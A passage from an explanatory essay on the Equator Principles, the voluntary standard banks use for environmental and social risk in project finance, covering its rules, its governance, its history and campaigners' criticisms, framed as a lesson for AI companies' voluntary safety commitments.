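# The Equator Principles: what a bank-signed standard without a regulator predicts for AI companies' safety commitments

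## What the Equator Principles are and how a bank applies them to a loan

The Equator Principles are ten rules that banks and other financial institutions adopt for judging and managing the environmental and social risks of the large projects they finance, such as dams, mines, pipelines and power plants. Ten banks launched them in 2003. The scheme's public register, *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*, now lists 126 institutions. A signatory promises not to lend to a project whose developer will not or cannot comply. The promise is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. Developers of the most capable AI models have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, so banks have twenty more years of experience with this kind of promise.

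### Project finance and the lender's leverage

The founding banks wrote the Principles for project finance, in which a bank relies mainly on the revenue of a single project for repayment and takes that project's assets as security. The borrower is usually a separate company that the developer sets up, and it is allowed only to build, own and run the project. Once the project has passed its completion tests, the lenders typically lose any claim on the borrower's parent companies. If a dam then sells no electricity, the lenders can recover little beyond the value of the dam itself.

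Because the loans are large, several banks often form a syndicate to lend together on common terms. One institution acts as agent and deals with the borrower for all the lenders.

A builder accepts conditions from these lenders because it needs their money years before the project earns any. The lenders pay the loan out in stages, so they can ask for evidence of good conduct before each payment. They also ask out of self-interest, because a blockade by villagers who lost their land, or a court order over a missing permit, stops the revenue that repays the loan.

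### Which loans the Principles cover

The Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles* (2020) is the fourth and current version, which bankers call EP4. It applies to five financial products in every country and industry.

| Financial product | When the Principles apply |
|---|---|
| Advice on project finance | The project costs US$10 million or more |
| Project finance | The project costs US$10 million or more |
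| Corporate loan for a project | Most of the loan goes to a project over which the borrower has operational control; the whole loan and the bank's own share are each at least US$50 million; the term is at least two years |
| Bridge loan (a short loan until longer-term money arrives) | The term is under two years, and the borrower intends to replace the loan with project finance or a corporate loan that would itself qualify |
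| Refinancing or purchase of a project | The original financing followed the Principles, the project has not changed materially, and it is not yet complete |

The corporate-loan row needs the most care, because an established company can repay such a loan from its whole business and spend it on many things. The Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (2020) gives examples. A US$500 million loan is within scope if US$300 million builds a new wind farm and the rest refinances old debt and covers general expenses, because more than half goes to one new project. A loan of the same size for spending across a company's existing operations is outside it.

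The minimum commitment per bank can also exclude large corporate loans. If fifteen banks each committed US$40 million from the outset to a US$600 million corporate loan for a refinery, none of them would have to apply the Principles. Project finance has no minimum per bank. A signatory may use the same procedures on loans outside the scope, but under the Implementation Note it should not call that "applying the Equator Principles".

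### The ten Principles in order

The Principles are written for lenders. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions* advises that a clause telling the borrower to comply with them is not usually enough, and that the lender should convert them into specific loan terms. Under most of the ten Principles, the bank therefore requires the borrower to produce something, and somebody checks it.

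Under Principle 1, the bank grades the project by its potential harm. Category A covers harm that is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B covers limited harm that is mostly confined to the site and largely reversible, and Category C covers minimal harm or none. Many later duties apply to every Category A project but to Category B projects only "as appropriate", and the bank decides what is appropriate. A Category C borrower usually has little to do beyond promising to obey local law.

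Under Principle 2, the borrower studies the project's likely effects. A Category A project needs a climate risk assessment and a full environmental and social impact assessment, which should cover human rights as well as pollution and wildlife. If a project in any category is likely to emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the borrower must also compare it with lower-emission alternatives. The borrower does all this work, and the bank must be satisfied with it.

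Principle 3 requires projects everywhere to comply with host-country law. Outside the Designated Countries, projects must also meet the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, and World Bank Group guidelines that give acceptable performance levels for each industry. The eight Performance Standards cover risk management, labour, pollution, community safety, land acquisition and resettlement, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. Because the signatories adopted these standards instead of writing their own, the IFC largely determines what a project must do to comply. The IFC is now revising the standards and expects to open a public consultation in January 2027. This is the first revision since 2012, according to *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*, a briefing by the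 advocacy group Bank Information Center.

A Designated Country is one whose laws and institutions the signatories presume to be strong, without examining its record. A country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and is on the World Bank's high-income list. On 1 March 2026 the Equator Principles website listed 35 such countries, including the United States, Chile and Hungary. Singapore is rich but does not qualify because it is outside the OECD.

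Under Principle 4, the borrower uses its assessment to write a management plan, which sets out how it will avoid, reduce or make up for each harm. If the project still falls short of the standards, the bank and the borrower agree on an Equator Principles Action Plan, typically a table of the gaps and the steps that will close them. A project can therefore get its loan before it fully complies, as long as the borrower has committed to a plan for complying.

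Under Principle 5, the borrower consults the people affected by the project, gives them the relevant documents in their own language and records the results. Performance Standard 7 also calls for the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples if a project would use or damage land they traditionally own or use, relocate them from it, or harm heritage essential to their identity. Under EP4, this consent need not be unanimous, and no individual or sub-group has a veto. An independent consultant evaluates the consultation. If the talks were in good faith but the consultant cannot tell whether they produced consent, the bank decides whether to accept the result as a "justified deviation" from the standard.

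Principle 6 requires the borrower to run a grievance mechanism through which residents and workers can complain about the project. It must be free to use and must not expose them to retaliation, and it should not prevent them from going to court.

Principle 7 requires an independent review of all Category A projects. A consultant examines the assessment, the plans and the consultation record, then advises the bank on whether the project complies and what an action plan should contain. EP4 defines an independent consultant as one "not directly tied to the client" and acceptable to the bank. In practice, the consultant can be more closely tied to the client than this suggests. The Equator Principles Association wrote model clauses for the previous version of the principles in its *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014), where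 "EPFI" means a signatory. Under those clauses, the borrower appoints the consultant on terms the lenders accept, much as if a company chose its own auditor subject to its bank's approval.

Principle 8 puts the results into the loan contract as covenants, which are binding promises by the borrower. Every borrower promises to obey host-country environmental and social law. Category A and B borrowers also promise to follow the management and action plans, to report at least once a year and, where it applies, to decommission the facility on agreed terms. These covenants give the voluntary standard legal force, but only between lender and borrower. EP4 expressly creates no rights for anyone, so a villager cannot sue under the Principles.

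When a borrower breaks a covenant, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If the borrower still does not comply within an agreed grace period, the bank "reserves the right to exercise remedies", up to declaring an event of default. The lenders may then cancel any money not yet paid out, demand the whole debt at once and seize the security, but they are not obliged to. There is some evidence that banks use these powers. Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, found that loans from the largest American signatories contain more environmental covenants, and that the banks enforce them by renegotiating or terminating loans. Their sample covers commercial lending, which is much broader than project finance.

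Under Principle 9, monitoring continues for the life of the loan. Either an independent consultant reports to the lenders, or the borrower hires outside experts to verify its monitoring figures. Principle 10 covers public reporting. The borrower posts a summary of the impact assessment online, heavy emitters publish their yearly emissions, and the bank publishes an annual report on its deals and procedures.

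Bankers make most of the important judgements in this process while competing for the deal. They choose the grade, decide how much to require of a Category B project, and accept or reject deviations. EP4 bans no industry. Under the signatories' competition law policy, published on the scheme's website, each bank should assume that any client can comply "with sufficient willingness and time".

### An invented example: a US$800 million dam

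Suppose a developer plans a hydroelectric dam in a country that is not a Designated Country. The dam will cost US$800 million. The developer has US$200 million and asks six signatories to lend the remaining US$600 million as project finance, US$100 million each. The reservoir will flood farmland, force 3,000 people to move, and cover part of a valley that an Indigenous community has fished for generations.

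The project costs eighty times the US$10 million threshold, so the Principles apply. Each of the six banks grades the dam and decides on its own whether to lend, because the signatories' policy rules out collective boycotts. All six choose Category A because flooding a valley is irreversible.

The developer commissions the impact assessment, which has to cover drought as well as displacement because a dry river is a climate risk to the project itself. The banks may add tests specific to dams. The Implementation Note mentions the World Commission on Dams and an IFC practice note on hydropower as possible sources for these tests.

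The consultant's project review finds two problems. The first is that national law compensates only farmers with registered title, which 1,000 of the 3,000 people lack, whereas Performance Standard 5 also protects occupants without title. The banks and the developer therefore agree on an action plan under which the developer will rehouse these 1,000 people and pay for the crops and buildings they lose. The second problem is that the community's leaders have accepted the dam, but several fishing families have not. The consultant reports that the talks were in good faith but that she cannot say whether the community has consented. The banks call the lack of clear consent a justified deviation and also require the developer to secure a new fishing site for the families.

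Lawyers then write these commitments into the loan. Under the 2014 model clauses, the borrower cannot draw any money until it has delivered its permits, the impact assessment and the consultant's report, and has agreed terms for monitoring. For sensitive projects, the lenders can also attach conditions to every later payment. If this loan comes in ten payments of US$60 million, then before each one the borrower certifies that its management plan is working and reports progress on every item in the action plan.

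After the third payment, the monitoring consultant finds 200 households still living in tents. The agent withholds the fourth payment and gives the borrower ninety days to finish the houses. If the borrower fails, the lenders may declare a default, cancel the remaining US$420 million and demand repayment of the US$180 million they have already lent. The threat is serious at this stage because the builder cannot finish without the money.

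The lenders' leverage would be much weaker after the tenth payment. They would then be demanding US$600 million from a company that owns one dam, and would have to take over the dam to recover much of it. A lender's leverage falls as construction proceeds, but some harms, such as a resettlement site where nobody can make a living, may become clear only later.

When the dam is ready to operate, the consultant confirms, as part of the completion test, that it has met the environmental and social requirements. Monitoring continues until the borrower has repaid the loan. If the loan runs for fifteen years and the dam operates for eighty, the lenders will have no say over the dam for most of its working life.

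### The same dam in a Designated Country

Most steps would stay the same after the move. The banks would still put the project in Category A, and the developer would still have to produce an impact assessment, consult residents, and accept a project review, covenants and monitoring.

Under Principle 3, the minimum standard changes from the IFC Performance Standards to host-country law, so the 1,000 people without title are entitled only to what that law grants them. The banks must still consider whether one or more of the Performance Standards "could be used as guidance" for particular risks. The Implementation Note gives large-scale resettlement as an example, so the banks should at least consider using the Performance Standards here, but they could still conclude that national law is good enough.

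Indigenous consent changes less. EP4 requires an independent consultant to compare the consultation with Performance Standard 7 wherever in the world the project is.

The Principles used to treat Designated Countries and other countries more differently. Under the 2013 version, signatories treated Principles 2, 4, 5 and 6 as automatically met if a project in a Designated Country followed local rules, according to the Implementation Note. Objections to how signatories had managed projects in those countries led to the 2020 revision, which requires banks to check how a project meets each Principle.

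### Who runs the scheme

The signatories elect a Steering Committee from among themselves, which currently includes BBVA, Crédit Agricole's corporate bank and Taiwan's E.SUN Commercial Bank. According to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* page, the office that does the daily work has a chief executive, a technical adviser and four part-time secretariat staff whose hours add up to two and a half full-time posts. Each signatory pays £7,500 in 2026. Even if all 126 pay in full, the total is £945,000, a small sum for a scheme whose members finance projects all over the world.

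A new member spends about 18 months as a probationary signatory and must pass an independent check of its procedures before it becomes a full one, according to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory to the EPs*. Only full signatories vote. Under the governance rules of the Equator Principles Association (2022), each signatory has one vote. A material change to the Principles needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and more than half of the signatories must take part. The results and individual votes stay confidential. A company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the Association as the scheme's legal body in 2024.

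No public authority supervises the Equator Principles. Some state bodies take part as members. UK Export Finance, the British government's export credit agency, adopted the Principles in 2016 and has a seat on the Steering Committee. The World Bank Group supplies the standards but has no role in enforcing them on signatories. The association's office checks that each annual report has arrived with the required contents, but does not verify the data or how a bank applies the Principles. It can remove a signatory from the list for failing to report or to pay. Under the 2022 rules, the association did not have "the authority or the capacity" to respond to concerns about how a particular bank had handled a particular project.

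Lenders can therefore call in the debt of a borrower that breaks its promises, but nobody has comparable power over a lender that breaks the Principles.

### Four versions

The signatories have rewritten the Principles three times, each time after consultation and a vote. Each revision widened the range of deals they cover.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Ten banks launch the Principles, for project finance costing US$50 million or more |
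| 2006 (EP2) | The threshold falls to US$10 million, and the IFC Performance Standards become the main yardstick |
| 2013 (EP3) | Corporate loans for projects and bridge loans come into scope, and large emitters must report greenhouse gases |
| 2020 (EP4) | Climate and human rights assessments become part of the process, and banks must look beyond local law in Designated Countries |

The signatories adopted EP4 on 18 November 2019, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Adoption of Equator Principles 4* (2019) reported, and planned to apply it from July 2020. The pandemic delayed the start to 1 October. Banks still apply the 2013 version to transactions they took on under it. The Equator Principles Steering Committee wrote in a letter to the campaign group BankTrack that EP4 is now under review and that any update will need a vote of all signatories.

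## The banks' case: a common standard that spreads through shared loans

The signatories argue that the Principles solve a competition problem. A bank that makes a developer rehouse villagers or move a pipeline adds to the developer's costs, and the developer can go to a bank that asks for less. If all the main lenders ask for the same things, a careful bank no longer loses the deal. The signatories also think the standard can work without a regulator, because project lenders often lend together and so spread it to one another, and because a bank that breaks a public promise faces criticism from campaigners and the press.

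### How ten lenders came to sign

Campaigners had been pressing the big project lenders for several years before the launch. Wright (2008), in *Environmental Governance in International Banking*, drew largely on interviews with bankers and IFC staff and concluded that this pressure was the main reason the banks acted together. Project finance was a small part of most banks' business but the easiest part to attack, because anyone could link a particular bank to a particular pipeline.

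Four banks, including Barclays, Citigroup and ABN AMRO, were under particular pressure. Barclays had helped arrange more than £200 million of loans for Asia Pulp and Paper, a company that stopped repaying its debts in March 2001. Friends of the Earth accused the bank of using customers' deposits to pay for deforestation in Indonesia, and organised demonstrations at its branches across Britain. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network ran protests and full-page newspaper advertisements against Citigroup. Dutch campaigners criticised ABN AMRO over Indonesian palm oil.

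The fourth bank, WestLB of Germany, had arranged a loan for a 500-kilometre oil pipeline across Ecuador on the condition that the project comply with World Bank standards. It insisted that the operators had complied, but it was relying on consultants its client had hired. In September 2002 Robert Goodland, a former World Bank specialist, reported "substantial violations" of all four World Bank policies that applied. WestLB was embarrassed despite having a standard because it had no independent check on compliance. Principle 7, on independent project review, deals with this weakness, at least for the riskiest projects.

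ABN AMRO had a different grievance. Herman Mulder, its co-head of risk management, told Wright that the bank had bid to lead the financing of a Venezuelan oil project on the condition that it meet World Bank standards, and had lost to an American bank that didn't require them. The next day Mulder happened to have breakfast with Peter Woicke, the head of the IFC, who suggested a workshop for project lenders. Mulder's account favors his own bank, but it fits what the banks did next.

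Mulder and Woicke invited about a dozen of the largest project lenders, and nine came to London in October 2002. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil project lending faces new environmental litmus test* (2003) reported that the IFC's Suellen Lazarus later compared the meeting to Alcoholics Anonymous, because most of the bankers began by denying that they had a problem. But others who attended recalled that ABN AMRO, Barclays and WestLB described projects that had gone wrong, and that Citigroup proposed a common framework. These four banks then worked on a draft.

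The banks considered writing their own standards and covering only oil, gas and mining. They chose the IFC's standards for all industries because drafting from scratch would have been slow and caused arguments over every clause. By one banker's account, lenders that campaigners had left alone asked why they should change practices that were working. Campaign groups also saw the draft and objected that it had no reporting requirement and no way to check compliance. More than 100 groups made the same objection in the Collevecchio Declaration.

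Ten banks announced the Principles on 4 June 2003: ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup, Crédit Lyonnais, Credit Suisse, HVB, Rabobank, Royal Bank of Scotland, WestLB and Westpac. IJGlobal's *Drawing the line*, a trade-press report of the launch, shows how the founders expected the scheme to work without penalties for banks. "The public arena will be the judge," Woicke said, although he thought the banks would eventually need some kind of auditor. Chris Beale of Citigroup said the penalty would be that a bad project got no finance, but that penalty falls on the developer. The founders were counting on bad publicity to discipline the banks themselves.

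### How a shared loan carries the standard

In theory, as Oil & Gas Journal explained, a whole project should meet the Principles if even one member of the syndicate has signed. Suppose only one of the six banks lending to the invented dam had signed. The developer could not resettle just a sixth of the villagers to IFC standards, so the signatory would have to get its conditions into the terms that all six banks share, or withdraw. If it succeeded, the other five would be lending to a better-run project without having signed the Principles.

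Whether the signatory succeeds depends on how badly the others need its US$100 million. If another bank is ready to take its place on easier terms, the signatory can stay out of the loan but cannot change the dam. Signatories gain influence as more banks sign, because replacements become harder to find. This is why the founders started recruiting at once and thought they could cover most large projects without enlisting every lender.

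By the same logic, the standard should influence borrowers before they approach a bank. A developer that expects to need a signatory's money has good reason to commission an IFC-standard assessment early, while it can still move the site or the route cheaply. Beale told IJGlobal that getting it right the first time saves money in the long run. The evidence for this is mostly bankers' own statements, though. In 2003, oil companies privately raised the possibility that borrowers would instead look for banks that had not signed, or get the money some other way.

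Signing also brings new people into the banks. Citigroup planned an environmental unit to check the grades its bankers gave to projects, and the IFC agreed to train staff at other signatories. Some banks did not hire specialists because, Beale said, they could not afford to. One consultant later called the Principles a Trojan horse that had brought a "first squadron of sustainability specialists" into the leading banks. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) quotes this remark and reports similar ones from interviews. The specialists still meet, though Equator Principles (2025) counted 110 representatives from only 50 signatories, well under half of the membership, at the first two days of that year's annual meeting in Istanbul.

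### From 10 signatories to 138

Membership grew for two decades, and BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) gives a peak of 138 before a wave of departures in 2024. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) concluded that the scheme had lost momentum after 2009, but its data end in 2014. The paper lists 92 signatories at the start of 2018, so the scheme had added fewer than six a year since its launch. The scheme then added 46 in about six years, or nearly eight a year.

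Supporters often cite the signatories' share of the market as well as their number. The published figures come from different databases and measure different things.

| Date | Signatories | Claimed market share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 10 | More than a third of project loans in 2002 (IJGlobal, from its own rankings) |
| October 2003 | 16 | 70% of project loans arranged in 2002 (Oil & Gas Journal, citing Dealogic) |
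| 2008 | More than 60 | More than 85% of the global market (Wright) |
| May 2012 | 77 | About 80% of cross-border lending since 2006 (Haack and colleagues, citing Infrastructure Journal) |
| Early 2018 | 92 | None given |
| Peak, by 2024 | 138 | None given |
| June 2026 | 126 | None given |

The first two shares both describe lending in 2002, but one is about twice the other. The six extra banks explain part of the gap, and the counting method may explain much of the rest. A large loan has several lead arrangers, the banks that negotiate its terms and organise the syndicate. A database can divide the loan among them or credit each with the full amount. Contreras and colleagues calculated market shares both ways, and the average share per bank in their sample was 0.5% by the first method and 5.3% by the second.

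So a claim that signatories have 80% of the market might mean that they lent 80% of the money, or only that at least one of them helped arrange 80% of the loans. The second meaning is still relevant to the banks' case, because one signatory is supposed to be enough to apply the standard to a shared loan, but it is a poor guide to how many lenders have committed themselves. A share of lending also can't show that the projects complied, because loan databases record who lent and how much, not whether displaced villagers got houses. The latest of these figures is more than a decade old, and several large American banks have since left the Principles.

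### Why banks sign

In an often-cited 2006 article, Christopher Wright and Alexis Rwabizambuga argued that banks sign to protect their reputations, and that the pressure to sign is strongest where campaign groups are active and regulation is strong. As evidence, they pointed out that most signatories had their headquarters in Western Europe or North America.

The later data support this better for the first signatories than for the scheme as a whole. Of the 14 banks that Contreras and colleagues record as signing in 2003, 12 came from those two regions, compared with two-thirds of all 60 signatories in their sample. But banks from those regions also account for about 65% of the observations in the sample, so the location of later signatories may largely reflect where the busy project lenders are. The comparison is rough because a busy bank appears in the sample many times.

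Contreras and colleagues tested whether lending alongside signatories makes a bank sign. They took 3,845 project finance loans from 2003 to 2014, arranged by 761 banks, and paired each bank with every other bank it had arranged loans with. This gave 18,729 observations, each covering one pair in one year. They then fitted a Cox model, which multiplies the baseline likelihood that an unsigned bank will sign at a given time by a factor for each condition that might matter. They measured the conditions with the previous year's data, and the strength of each partnership with five years of shared loans.

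One condition was how much a signatory depended on the unsigned bank. The researchers call this peer pressure. Their theory is that a signatory wants its regular partners to sign so that they share the work of assessing projects and make the scheme more respectable. The effect was moderate. An unsigned bank with a part in about 17% of the signatory's loans had a 55% adoption rate after 12 years, against 40% for one with a part in only 1%. These rates are much more useful for comparing banks than for forecasting, since only 60 of the 761 banks, about 8%, ever signed. The motive is also uncertain. The paper cites earlier work that found assessing a project costs a tiny fraction of the bank's fee, so saving on assessments can hardly be a strong reason to recruit a partner.

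Banks that relied heavily on one signatory had an adoption rate of about 30% after 12 years, against 65% for those that relied on it very little. This is surprising, because a bank would be expected to sign to keep a major partner. The safer reading is that banks with few partners tend not to sign, whoever the partners are. The adoption rate also fell as banks relied more heavily on a partner that had not signed, and by the paper's estimates it fell faster. The paper suggests instead that close partners learn the procedures, remain acceptable to signatories, and keep the freedom to lend on other terms elsewhere. That would be free-riding, which would weaken the banks' case.

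Campaigns had the largest effect. An unsigned bank of average market share was 67% more likely to sign if BankTrack had listed a project it financed as harmful. Bigger banks were more likely to sign in general, but campaigns had less effect on them, and by the paper's figures the effect disappeared at a market share about one percentage point above the average.

This can be true even though campaigns influenced some of the biggest lenders in the world at the founding. The large banks that cared most about campaigns had mostly signed by the end of 2003, and those that remained had already shown they could put up with criticism.

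These results are all correlations. Banks that lend together also resemble one another in ways that a loan database does not record, so some of the apparent peer pressure may be similar banks making similar choices. The study does support a modest version of the claim that the standard spreads through shared loans. But it found that working with an average signatory rather than an average non-signatory made only a small difference, and concluded that a scheme of this kind needs a large group of signatories from the start.

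### Whether banks that sign for show become bound

Haack and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Principles, answer the complaint that many banks signed only to look good by arguing that an insincere promise can still change the bank that makes it. Signing takes little effort, so many banks sign. Critics then compare the promise with the bank's conduct. The bank cannot easily admit that it was insincere, so it promises to do better and gives somebody the job of keeping the new promise. That person brings the critics' demands into the bank, and managers start to act on them, partly to avoid embarrassment. Haack and colleagues call the first part of this process "moral entrapment" and the gradual change that follows "creeping commitment".

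They interviewed 42 bankers, campaigners and others who knew the field between 2009 and 2011, and coded more than 750 documents published from 2003 to 2010. In the early years the banks talked mostly about how many institutions had signed and why signing was good for business, while campaigners talked about weak implementation. From about 2007 the banks began to discuss implementation too, describing the procedures, training and reporting they had introduced or intended to introduce. A banker responsible for compliance recalled that colleagues had first called greater transparency impossible but later saw advantages in it. A campaigner said that the banks resist a demand and then, some years later, adopt a watered-down version of it.

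The most telling evidence is that several representatives of banks that had not signed said their banks had stayed out because the Principles "may get out of control". They would have had no reason to worry about this if they had expected the Principles to remain an empty promise.

However, the study tracks only talk. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of change inside any individual bank, and that it cannot tell whether criticism caused the banks to change what they talked about. A bank could adopt its critics' language and keep lending as before. The study still concludes that easy entry may work better than strict entry, because strict rules would have kept most banks out and left critics with nothing to hold them to.

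The argument would be weaker if banks talked about implementation for years while financing the same projects on the same terms, repeated a promise without ever carrying it out, or dropped the Principles once membership became inconvenient, as some have since 2024. If entrapment works, leaving should become harder the longer a bank has been a member.

The history of the rules gives the theory mixed support. Campaigners complained in 2003 that the draft had no reporting requirement, and the 2006 revision strengthened reporting, much as the theory predicts. They also asked for a way to hold banks to their commitments. In 2019 the association promised to consider a central complaints procedure, but according to BankTrack its chair has since said there will not be one.

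## The campaigners' case: a good reputation without a change in conduct

Haack and colleagues thought that critics could gradually hold banks to a promise made for show. BankTrack, a network of campaign groups, has been trying to do this for more than twenty years and has mostly been disappointed by the results. It has acknowledged that signatories got better at applying their procedures, but it complains that the procedures seldom stop a harmful project and that a bank that finances one can still cite its Equator Principles membership as evidence of good conduct.

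### What campaigners asked for and what the banks adopted

A coalition that included Friends of the Earth, the Rainforest Action Network and WWF-UK wrote the *Collevecchio Declaration* in 2002 and launched it in January 2003, five months before the Principles. The same groups founded BankTrack a year later. More than 200 organisations had endorsed the text by the time of a later version, the *Collevecchio Declaration on Financial Institutions and Sustainability*. The table compares the declaration's six commitments with the text the banks adopted in June 2003.

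| What the groups asked of banks | What the banks adopted |
|---|---|
| Sustainability: give it equal weight with shareholder returns in all lending, investing, underwriting and advice; move money from fossil fuels to renewable energy | Rules for project finance only, where the project costs US$50 million or more; no targets for what a bank finances |
| Do no harm: grade deals by sensitivity, use the best standards for each industry, set no-go zones | Banks grade projects A, B or C and use the IFC's standards in poorer countries; no place or industry is off limits |
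| Responsibility: bear the full social and environmental costs that deals impose on communities | No rights for anyone and no liability for the banks |
| Accountability: respect a community's right to "say no"; support laws that give affected people more influence | The borrower consults affected people, and the bank decides whether it is satisfied |
| Transparency: publish annual reports in a recognised format; presume in favour of disclosure | The borrower publishes its assessment or a summary; the banks need publish nothing |
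| Markets: support regulation that makes companies pay for the harm they do | Nothing |

The banks accepted much of what the groups had asked for on grading and assessing deals, but few of their other demands. The day before the launch, eight groups responded in Rainforest Action Network's *Collective NGO Analysis of the Equator Principles* (2003). They applauded the effort but declined to endorse the Principles, writing that they "fall far short of" the Declaration.

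The banks' failure to meet the Declaration is weak evidence for the campaigners' case, because the Declaration described an ideal. A Rainforest Action Network campaigner later said that the campaigners had wanted to set the goalposts before the banks did. The banks' selective use of the IFC's rules is better evidence. BankTrack's *Principles, Profits or just PR?* (2004) points out that they adopted the IFC's standards but not its list of activities it will not finance, its disclosure policy or its ombudsman, who hears complaints from people affected by projects. The IFC already had all three, so the banks cannot have left them out because they were hard to draft.

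### Whether a project gets the money

Most of the conditions in the 2003 text call for a document or a step, such as a grade, an assessment, a plan, a consultation or a covenant. The banks promised to refuse a loan only if the borrower would not or could not comply. So a developer can do serious damage and still qualify if it studies the damage, consults people about it, and reduces or compensates for it as the standards require. In the invented dam example, the banks negotiated over houses and fishing sites but never had to decide whether flooding the valley was acceptable.

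The IFC's standards contain some substantive limits, and under a footnote in EP4, projects in some areas may not be acceptable for financing. During the last revision, the consultancy BSR advised the signatories to replace "may not" with "will not" to match the IFC's guidance. The Equator Principles Association declined, according to its *EPA Response to Feedback During Review of the EPs* (2019).

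BankTrack looked for projects that the Principles had stopped. In December 2003 it wrote to the signatories about five projects that worried it, including an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey and a group of dams in Iceland. It reported that by June 2004 nobody had cancelled or suspended any of the projects that campaigners had considered highly controversial when the banks signed.

One year was a short time to judge the Principles by, and rejected loans are hard to see. Bankers told BankTrack in private that they did turn projects down, but would not name any for fear of losing clients. Royal Bank of Canada declined to finance a disputed Romanian mine after signing, but BankTrack could not tell whether the Principles were the reason. The evidence from the early years therefore does not show how often the Principles stop a loan. The campaigners have a better example in the later Dakota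 Access oil pipeline in the United States, which BankTrack's Hannah Greep calls "fully Equator compliant" but disastrous for Indigenous communities.

### Who writes the rules

The signatories consult campaigners before each revision but decide for themselves which advice to take. In 2019 BSR recommended a second round of public consultation on the draft of EP4, and the association declined.

Campaigners also accuse the banks of trying to weaken the standards they had adopted from the World Bank Group. In April 2004 eleven signatories wrote to James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank, about an independent review of its oil, gas and mining investments. They opposed a recommendation that countries should be well governed before the World Bank Group invests in them, and a proposal that developers should seek the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities. They argued that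 adopting the standards had made them "important stakeholders", and said they expected the World Bank to consult them fully on any changes.

BankTrack's members were outraged. Banks that had won praise for adopting public standards were using their adoption of those standards to resist stricter ones that they would then have had to follow. It is hard to tell how much the letter achieved. The IFC's current standards call for the consent of Indigenous peoples in some circumstances but do not give other communities the same protection.

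### Whose risk the banks manage

In the preamble to the 2003 text, the banks wrote that the Principles would bring "significant benefits to ourselves, our customers and other stakeholders" and help them manage their own exposure to risk. Greep (2020), in *At last, EP4 is launched*, argues that all four versions have kept this focus on the banks' own risk. In her account, banks look at risks to the project and treat good results for people and nature as a means of getting the loan repaid. She wants them to assess the risks that a project creates for everybody else.

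O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, in *The structuration of issue-based fields* (2015), trace this focus to the founding banks. Campaigners had complained about harm to communities. The banks reframed that harm as a risk to lenders, because credit committees already knew how to handle risk and other banks would easily accept the idea. Responsible project finance had no agreed definition yet, so the banks, which had the money and expertise, largely defined it themselves.

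How much this matters depends on how often a lender's interests coincide with those of the people living near a project. They often do, as when a blockade threatens repayment, but much less so when the people affected are too poor or frightened to protest, when the damage appears after the last repayment, or when it falls on the world as a whole. EP4 partly answers the objection. Signatories now accept a responsibility to respect human rights under United Nations guidelines, and the climate assessment should consider, "as appropriate", whether a project fits the host country's climate commitments. Greep's claim that the Principles deal "solely" with risks to the project is therefore too strong for the current version, although affected people still cannot enforce any of it.

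### How the banks gained credibility and lost some of it

Campaigners now complain about the banks' credibility, which they helped to create. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer (2009), in *Stakeholder perspectives on a financial sector legitimation process*, drew on interviews with leaders of campaign groups, documents and direct observation. They found that the groups conferred "a nominal level of legitimacy" on the banks' project lending, and that this later unravelled, mainly because the groups saw too little accountability in the scheme as a whole, in individual banks and on individual projects. The study mostly gives the campaigners' side and stops in 2006.

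The 2015 paper adds interviews with bankers and extends the account to 2008. About eighteen months after the launch, campaigners told the banks that the scheme was not working and asked for a system to hold them to account. An Italian campaigner remembered the answer as "no, forget it". The bankers explained that they worked under strict confidentiality rules and thought no bank had the right to tell another how to run its business. One also said that a rigid scheme with formal obligations would never have been launched.

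Some bankers nevertheless shared the campaigners' view of other members. By 2007 about forty institutions had signed, but only 10 to 15 were active. A British banker complained that others were using the Principles as "some sort of environmental PR". Some members had no project finance business, so signing could hardly have changed their lending. BankTrack called such members free riders.

The same research shows that campaigners got results. The banks added a reporting duty in 2006, and by 2008 most signatories met its minimum terms. BankTrack's coordinator believed those terms would not exist without the campaigners' recommendations. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer conclude that campaigners moved the banks further than earlier research on corporate reporting would suggest, although the banks kept control of the terms.

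The evidence is mixed on whether signing encourages a bank to do more than the Principles require. BankTrack praised Citigroup in 2004 for a forest policy that the bank saw as an extension of its commitment. By the following year, according to BankTrack's *Unproven Principles* (2005), six banks were applying the Principles to smaller projects or to some corporate loans, though they had no obligation to. But Dutch environmental groups believed that ABN AMRO had limited part of its new oil and gas policy to the IFC's standards to stay consistent with the Principles. If they were right, a common standard can hold back a bank that would otherwise have done more.

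### Fossil fuels as the test

Climate change is a hard case for rules about preparation. A coal plant's owners can resettle its neighbours fairly, meet local pollution limits and repay their loan on time, and the plant can still emit carbon dioxide for decades. The lenders may never bear any of the cost of those emissions.

In EP4 the signatories support the objectives of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming. Greep objects that they added no rule against financing coal plants, oil pipelines or Arctic drilling. In October 2021 BankTrack published a report, *Equator Compliant Climate Destruction*, on how banks finance fossil fuels under the Principles.

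BankTrack's website profiles 50 disputed projects linked to the Principles, and 34 of them involve coal, oil or gas. BankTrack chose these projects because it objected to them, so the proportion is weak evidence about signatories' lending as a whole. Outsiders would struggle to make a full count because signatories name a project only if the client agrees. Even with a full count, they would need a comparison with other lenders to tell whether signatories finance fewer fossil fuel projects than they would have without the Principles.

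Signatories never promised to stop financing fossil fuels, so a loan to a coal plant is not in itself a breach. Campaigners object that a bank can keep its promise in full and still finance new coal plants. A customer who wants to avoid banks that lend to coal learns nothing useful from the list of signatories.

### What the campaigners have won

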